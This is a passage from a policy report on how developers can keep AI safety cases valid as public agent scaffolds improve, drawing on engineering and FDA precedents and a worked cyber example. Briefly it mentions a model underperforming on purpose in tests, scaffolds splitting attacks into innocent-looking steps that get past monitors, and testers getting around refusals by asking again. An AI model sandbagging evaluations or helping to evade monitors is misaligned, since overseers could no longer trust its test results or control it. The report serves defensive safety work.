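| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Sixfold, shared with training | At the next three-monthly test |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes, to match realistic attackers | Yes, but no figure | After six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, the best available | Allowance for uncertainty, but no figure | For major agents and features from OpenAI |
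| EU Code, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but no figure | If it seriously undermines the safety report |
| California's SB 53 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Should rules apply to models or agents?

Most of these rules apply to a model, or to an agent that the model's own developer offers. Critics object that the danger comes from whole agents, which other people can build and change. Thresholds for dangerous skills often account for this already. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, for example, refers to a model with tools, but the company cannot test every set of tools customers might add.

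*Safety Under Scaffolding* gives the critics some support. The study tested six models with three scaffolds and without any, scoring about 60,000 answers on four safety benchmarks. One benchmark measured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. With a scaffold that splits up a task and merges the results, Claude Opus 4.6's score for avoiding sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A regulator who had tested only one of these models with this scaffold would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The study recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold.

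The same study also supports the opposing view. On average, the two other scaffolds changed safety scores by less than one point, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. If that pattern held more widely, a regulator with a limited budget might learn more from a better set of tests than from another scaffold. But these benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, and scaffolds can have much larger effects on skills such as hacking.

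Defenders of rules for models reply that regulating every scaffold is impractical. A simple scaffold is a short program, and anyone with access to a model can write one. Testing six models with 50 scaffolds would mean 300 combinations, and many would be out of date within weeks. Attackers would not register their scaffolds, so the paperwork would fall mainly on honest programmers. A model's developer is much easier to find, and unless it has published the weights, it can restrict access for everyone at once.

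The AI Act has separate rules for complete AI systems, but the strictest ones mostly depend on the system's intended purpose, such as choosing job applicants. They help when a company sells an agent for a known purpose, but do little about someone who privately turns a general-purpose model into a hacking agent.

Regulators could account for scaffold improvements while leaving the duty with the model's developer. They could require the developer to retest its available models whenever public scaffolds improve by a set amount on a standard test, or at fixed intervals if nobody can agree on the amount. Customers would not need permission to write software. Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025 came close to this, because they treated accumulated tooling improvements as a reason to retest even an unchanged model.

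Retesting would take developers time and money, and it would often show that an old model was still much less capable than a new one. A regulator could exempt models that score far below every threshold. Models with published weights are a harder case, because the developer could use a retest to warn the public about a new danger but could no longer withdraw the model.

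## How can a safety case be kept valid after deployment?

To keep a safety case valid, a developer has to notice when a better scaffold appears, work out which claims it undermines, and restrict the model while testers recheck those claims. A developer can do all of this for a model it runs on its own computers. Once the weights are public, the developer can still retest the model but can't restrict or withdraw it.

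### Tracing what a change undermines

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Kelly and McDermid (2001) proposed a method in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* after discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They describe how an important change can look harmless. For example, the safety case for a train may assume that drivers respond to a warning buzzer. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, which makes the assumption false even though nobody has altered the train.

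The method uses a diagram that links each claim to the evidence for it and to the context it assumes. In the damage phase, engineers identify what has changed, mark the affected parts of the diagram and follow the links to see what else might be affected. In the recovery phase, they choose a repair, then work down from the most general damaged claim until the evidence supports every claim again.

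One of the paper's examples is a control system for a nuclear reactor that must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers later find a fault in the analysis software. This undermines the 2.7-second figure and might undermine the 5-second claim, but the tests still support that claim by a wide margin. The engineers could drop the analysis and accept a weaker argument, but a better repair is to correct the software and run the analysis again. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they update that figure and keep the 5-second claim.

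When a piece of evidence comes into doubt, so do the claims that rely on it. Doubts about context also affect everything lower in the argument that assumes the same context. In an inability argument, the context for almost every test result includes the assumption that the developer's scaffold is about as good as any in public use, so a single new scaffold can call many claims into question.

Kelly and McDermid recommend two features that help a safety case survive changes. One is a safety margin, which they compare to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs damage that would otherwise reach the main claim. The other is independent evidence, like the reactor's analysis and tests. Two tests of an AI model that use the same weak scaffold are not independent, because a better scaffold could overturn both results.

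### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires new approval for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law passed in December 2022, manufacturers can instead ask the FDA to approve a list of future changes along with the device. The FDA explained how to do this for devices that use AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024, reissued August 2025).

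A plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes. A manufacturer might retrain the software on new data to make it more accurate, let it accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a particular group of patients. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

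The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original, which should reveal a gradual decline too small to notice from one version to the next. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and not release that version.

A manufacturer will probably need new approval for a significant change that is not in the plan or is made by methods the plan doesn't describe, and for most changes to the plan itself. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales of a device or have it seized if it departs from its approved plan.

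AI developers could use similar plans for their own scaffolds. A company might list a longer memory and a better search tool as planned upgrades, and specify which tests for dangerous skills each must go through before release. The model would have to perform badly enough to pass these tests, whereas a medical device has to perform well enough. The plan would not cover scaffolds built by customers, which people may already be using by the time the developer hears about them. With a medical device, the old version stays in use until the new one passes its tests.

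### When an added input changes the rules

The FDA does not regulate decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must give recommendations to health professionals without replacing their judgement, and it must let them check the reasons for its advice. Programs for urgent decisions don't qualify, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check.

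The FDA used to require exempt programs to offer more than one option. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA issues updated guidance loosening regulatory approach to certain digital health tools*, the apparent aim was to stop doctors from deferring to the software. The FDA now generally allows a single recommendation if only one is medically appropriate.

But adding one input can still bring a program under the rules. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose the infection, the FDA treats it as a device. Changing what a program predicts can have the same effect, as when a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems starts predicting the risk over the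 next 24 hours.

This is a useful precedent for AI agents because an added tool can trigger regulation even if the core program stays the same. It works for medical software partly because the maker decides which inputs to add and can be held responsible for them.

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on several issues, including how to monitor these devices after release. The paper's approach to risk considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports the approach. A scaffold that lets a model act without waiting for a doctor could therefore increase the risk on the first measure, even if the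 model's medical knowledge stayed the same. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

### Monitoring, revision and emergencies

For AI models that could help with cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues propose that developers attach three kinds of evidence to the safety case. The first is evidence of adequate monitoring of the model, what people build with it, and new attack methods in general. Developers would probably need help from governments and security companies, which see attacks that a developer would miss. The second is a revision protocol, a written procedure for updating the safety case when circumstances change. The third is an emergency protocol for taking the model offline quickly if the safety case is failing.

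These measures support the template's claim about novel attacks. A better scaffold more often threatens the claim about conventional attacks, which the template protects mainly by setting a conservative threshold and watching for new scaffolds. A developer would benefit from applying the revision and emergency protocols to both claims.

Goemans and colleagues identify two defeaters but leave the solutions to future work. First, harm could happen faster than the developer can notice and respond. If a developer takes a week to hear about a scaffold and two weeks to retest the model, attackers have three weeks to use the scaffold. Second, developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from sale, so they might always find a reason to run another test first.

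Deciding in advance which results will trigger which restrictions would help with both problems. Some restrictions could start automatically, before anyone has time to argue about them. Setting triggers in advance doesn't remove the commercial incentive, since the developer could still choose ones that rarely go off. Outsiders would therefore need to see the triggers before release.

### Safety cases with warning indicators

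*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) suggests partly automating this process with safety performance indicators, an idea borrowed from work on self-driving cars. Each indicator is a measurement linked to a particular claim, with a limit set in advance. When the measurement crosses the limit, software flags the claim and people decide what to do.

Cârlan and colleagues apply this to the template by Goemans and colleagues. They stress that the original argument must still be sound, especially where the possible harm is severe, because indicators can only show problems that someone thought to measure. The method also partly addresses a concern of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, who wanted developers to state what behaviour would invalidate a safety case.

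### A revision from start to finish

Suppose a company offers a model through its own service. The model scored 30% on 100 private hacking tasks, and the capability threshold is 50%. The company allows 8 points for chance and 10 for better tooling during a six-month deployment window, for a total of 48%. It monitors three indicators:

| Indicator | Limit | Claim in doubt if the limit is crossed |
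|---|---|---|
| Best public score for the model on an open hacking benchmark | 5 points above the company's own score | The testers' scaffold is about as good as any in public use |
| Monthly rerun of the private tasks with the best public scaffold | 40% | Later tooling will add no more than 10 points |
| Investigations of suspicious customers | One successful attack of a kind the model failed in testing | The private tasks represent real attacks |

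Two months after release, a programmer publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score on the open benchmark from the company's 44% to 58%. This triggers the first indicator.

The claim that the testers' scaffold is about as good as any in public use is now false. The score of 30% is still a correct measurement of the old agent, but it is no longer good evidence that the model stays below 50% with public tools. That casts doubt on the claim that the model cannot give a non-expert the skills of an apprentice, and therefore on the main claim about cyber risk. The company records why its measurements of how well apprentices do without AI are unaffected.

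The company also has to check its other safety cases. If the new scaffold is good at general planning, it may undermine the company's tests of biological skills too. The diagram for the cyber case wouldn't show this. Kelly and McDermid warn that such diagrams leave out some connections between pieces of evidence.

The same day, the company limits how many times most customers can retry a security task and how long an agent can work on one unattended, because the scaffold needs both retries and long unattended runs. The company cannot reliably block the scaffold itself, because a programmer could reword the prompts. Security teams whose identity the company has checked keep full access, and ordinary chat and programming continue as before.

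Meanwhile, testers run the new scaffold on the private tasks. They spend a few days adapting it, since attackers would do the same, and allow as many attempts as an attacker could afford. The next step depends on the score.

If the model scores 37%, the new scaffold has used up 7 of the 10 points allowed for better tooling. Adding the remaining 3 points and 8 for chance still gives 48%, so the safety case holds until the end of the six months and the company can lift the restrictions. But the company can't renew the case on the same terms, because a new window would need a new 10-point allowance, which would bring the total to 55%.

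If the model scores 46%, it is still below the threshold, but adding 8 points for chance gives 54%. The safety case has failed, and the restrictions stay. Kelly and McDermid suggest considering three kinds of repair:

- **Changing the requirement.** The company could raise the threshold to 60%, but this would be reasonable only if it had new evidence that 50% was too low. Otherwise it would just be hiding the problem.
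- **Narrowing the context.** It could offer the model only to partners whose scaffolds it can test.
- **Finding more evidence.** A larger set of tasks would reduce the allowance for chance, but even with no allowance for chance, only 4 points would be left for later tooling.

In this example, the programmer published the scaffold and its score. If an attacker had built the scaffold and kept it secret, the first two indicators would not have changed. The company would have had to rely on investigating its customers' activity, which is slower and raises privacy questions.

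### What changes when weights are public

Most of the company's response would be impossible for a model with public weights:

| Step | Model served by its developer | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a better scaffold | From public scores and customers' activity | Mostly from public scores |
| Retest the model | Yes | Yes, and outsiders can do so too |
| Limit attempts or long runs | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
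| Add safeguards | Yes | Users can remove them or keep an older copy |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights | No |

Public weights do have some advantages for revision. Independent researchers can test the model with any scaffold without permission, so they may find problems sooner. The developer can also warn the public, help defenders fix the kinds of flaws the model is good at finding, and hold back its next model. But none of this makes the released model less capable, so Goemans and colleagues think a safety case for a model with public weights requires more foresight.

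Public models also affect what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a private one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the best public models had similar cyber skills to leading private models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a public model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The upper figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In one, the model had to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

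AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also did little to tune its methods to the public models, which probably made them look slightly less capable than they are. It warns that public models may not match the large jump in cyber skills that private models made in April 2026.

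Suppose a better scaffold appears nine months after a private model's release, and the developer withdraws the model. If public models still trail private ones by 4 to 7 months, a public model with similar skills has already been available for 2 to 5 months, and attackers can use the scaffold with that instead. Withdrawal would still inconvenience some attackers, but it would protect people much less than in the first few months after release.

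Public models can also make repeated attempts cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a public model, cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

### When to stop relying on inability

A developer has to stop relying on inability when the test score, plus a reasonable allowance for error and later tooling, reaches the threshold. In the worked example, this happens at a score of 46%, four points below the threshold. The developer should also stop if it can no longer test the model well enough to estimate that total, for instance because the model solves nearly all the tasks or may be underperforming on purpose.

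Ideally, the developer prepares a replacement before the inability argument fails. A control argument requires safeguards and evidence that they work against people trying to get around them. A trustworthiness argument requires evidence about how the model behaves when it could do harm. Both take time to produce, so a developer that waits until its inability argument fails may have to choose between withdrawing a popular model and leaving it available without a valid safety case. In the worked example, a good time to start would be after the 37% score, because the company would then know that it couldn't renew the case on the same terms.

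Better scaffolds can undermine the new argument too, for instance by splitting an attack into innocent-looking steps that a monitor misses. The developer still needs indicators, but these now have to measure how often attacks get past the safeguards.

Once a model's weights are public, there may be no good replacement for an inability argument. AISI notes that developers can't apply monitoring or user bans to every copy, and that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. If a developer can't make a convincing inability argument for a model before publishing its weights, it would be safer to keep them private.

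### The cost of frequent revision

Revising a safety case takes a lot of skilled work. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of research on the subject, found that companies still do it by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. Researchers have proposed partly automated methods, but these tend to flag many more claims than a change affects, and someone has to check each one.

Computing costs are less of a problem for cyber tests. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.6, or about $850 for ten runs. The staff time needed to adapt a new scaffold and work out why an agent failed would probably cost far more. Biological tests with human volunteers are slower and harder to repeat, so a developer might reasonably revise the biological parts of its safety case less often.

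False alarms are another drawback. A developer that checks ten indicators every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, can expect six false alarms a year. If each one leads to two weeks of restrictions, customers could lose full access for up to 12 weeks of the year. Staff might also start dismissing alarms without investigating, as train drivers do with a buzzer that sounds too often. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real problems.

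Frequent revision can also make a safety case worse, because rushed tests tend to be poorer, as Anthropic found. Each revision also gives a developer another chance to loosen a requirement that its model is about to fail. Publishing every change and the reasons for it would make such loosening easier to spot.

Developers don't have to revise the whole case every time somebody publishes a scaffold. Kelly and McDermid allow engineers to save up some changes and deal with them together. An AI developer could do this for small improvements, perhaps retesting every three months, and respond immediately only when a scaffold beats the testers' own by a set amount. Several small improvements could add up to a large one between tests, so the safety margin would have to cover three months of them. Models far below the threshold could go longer between tests, while a model within a few points of it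 might need testing so often that building good safeguards would be cheaper.
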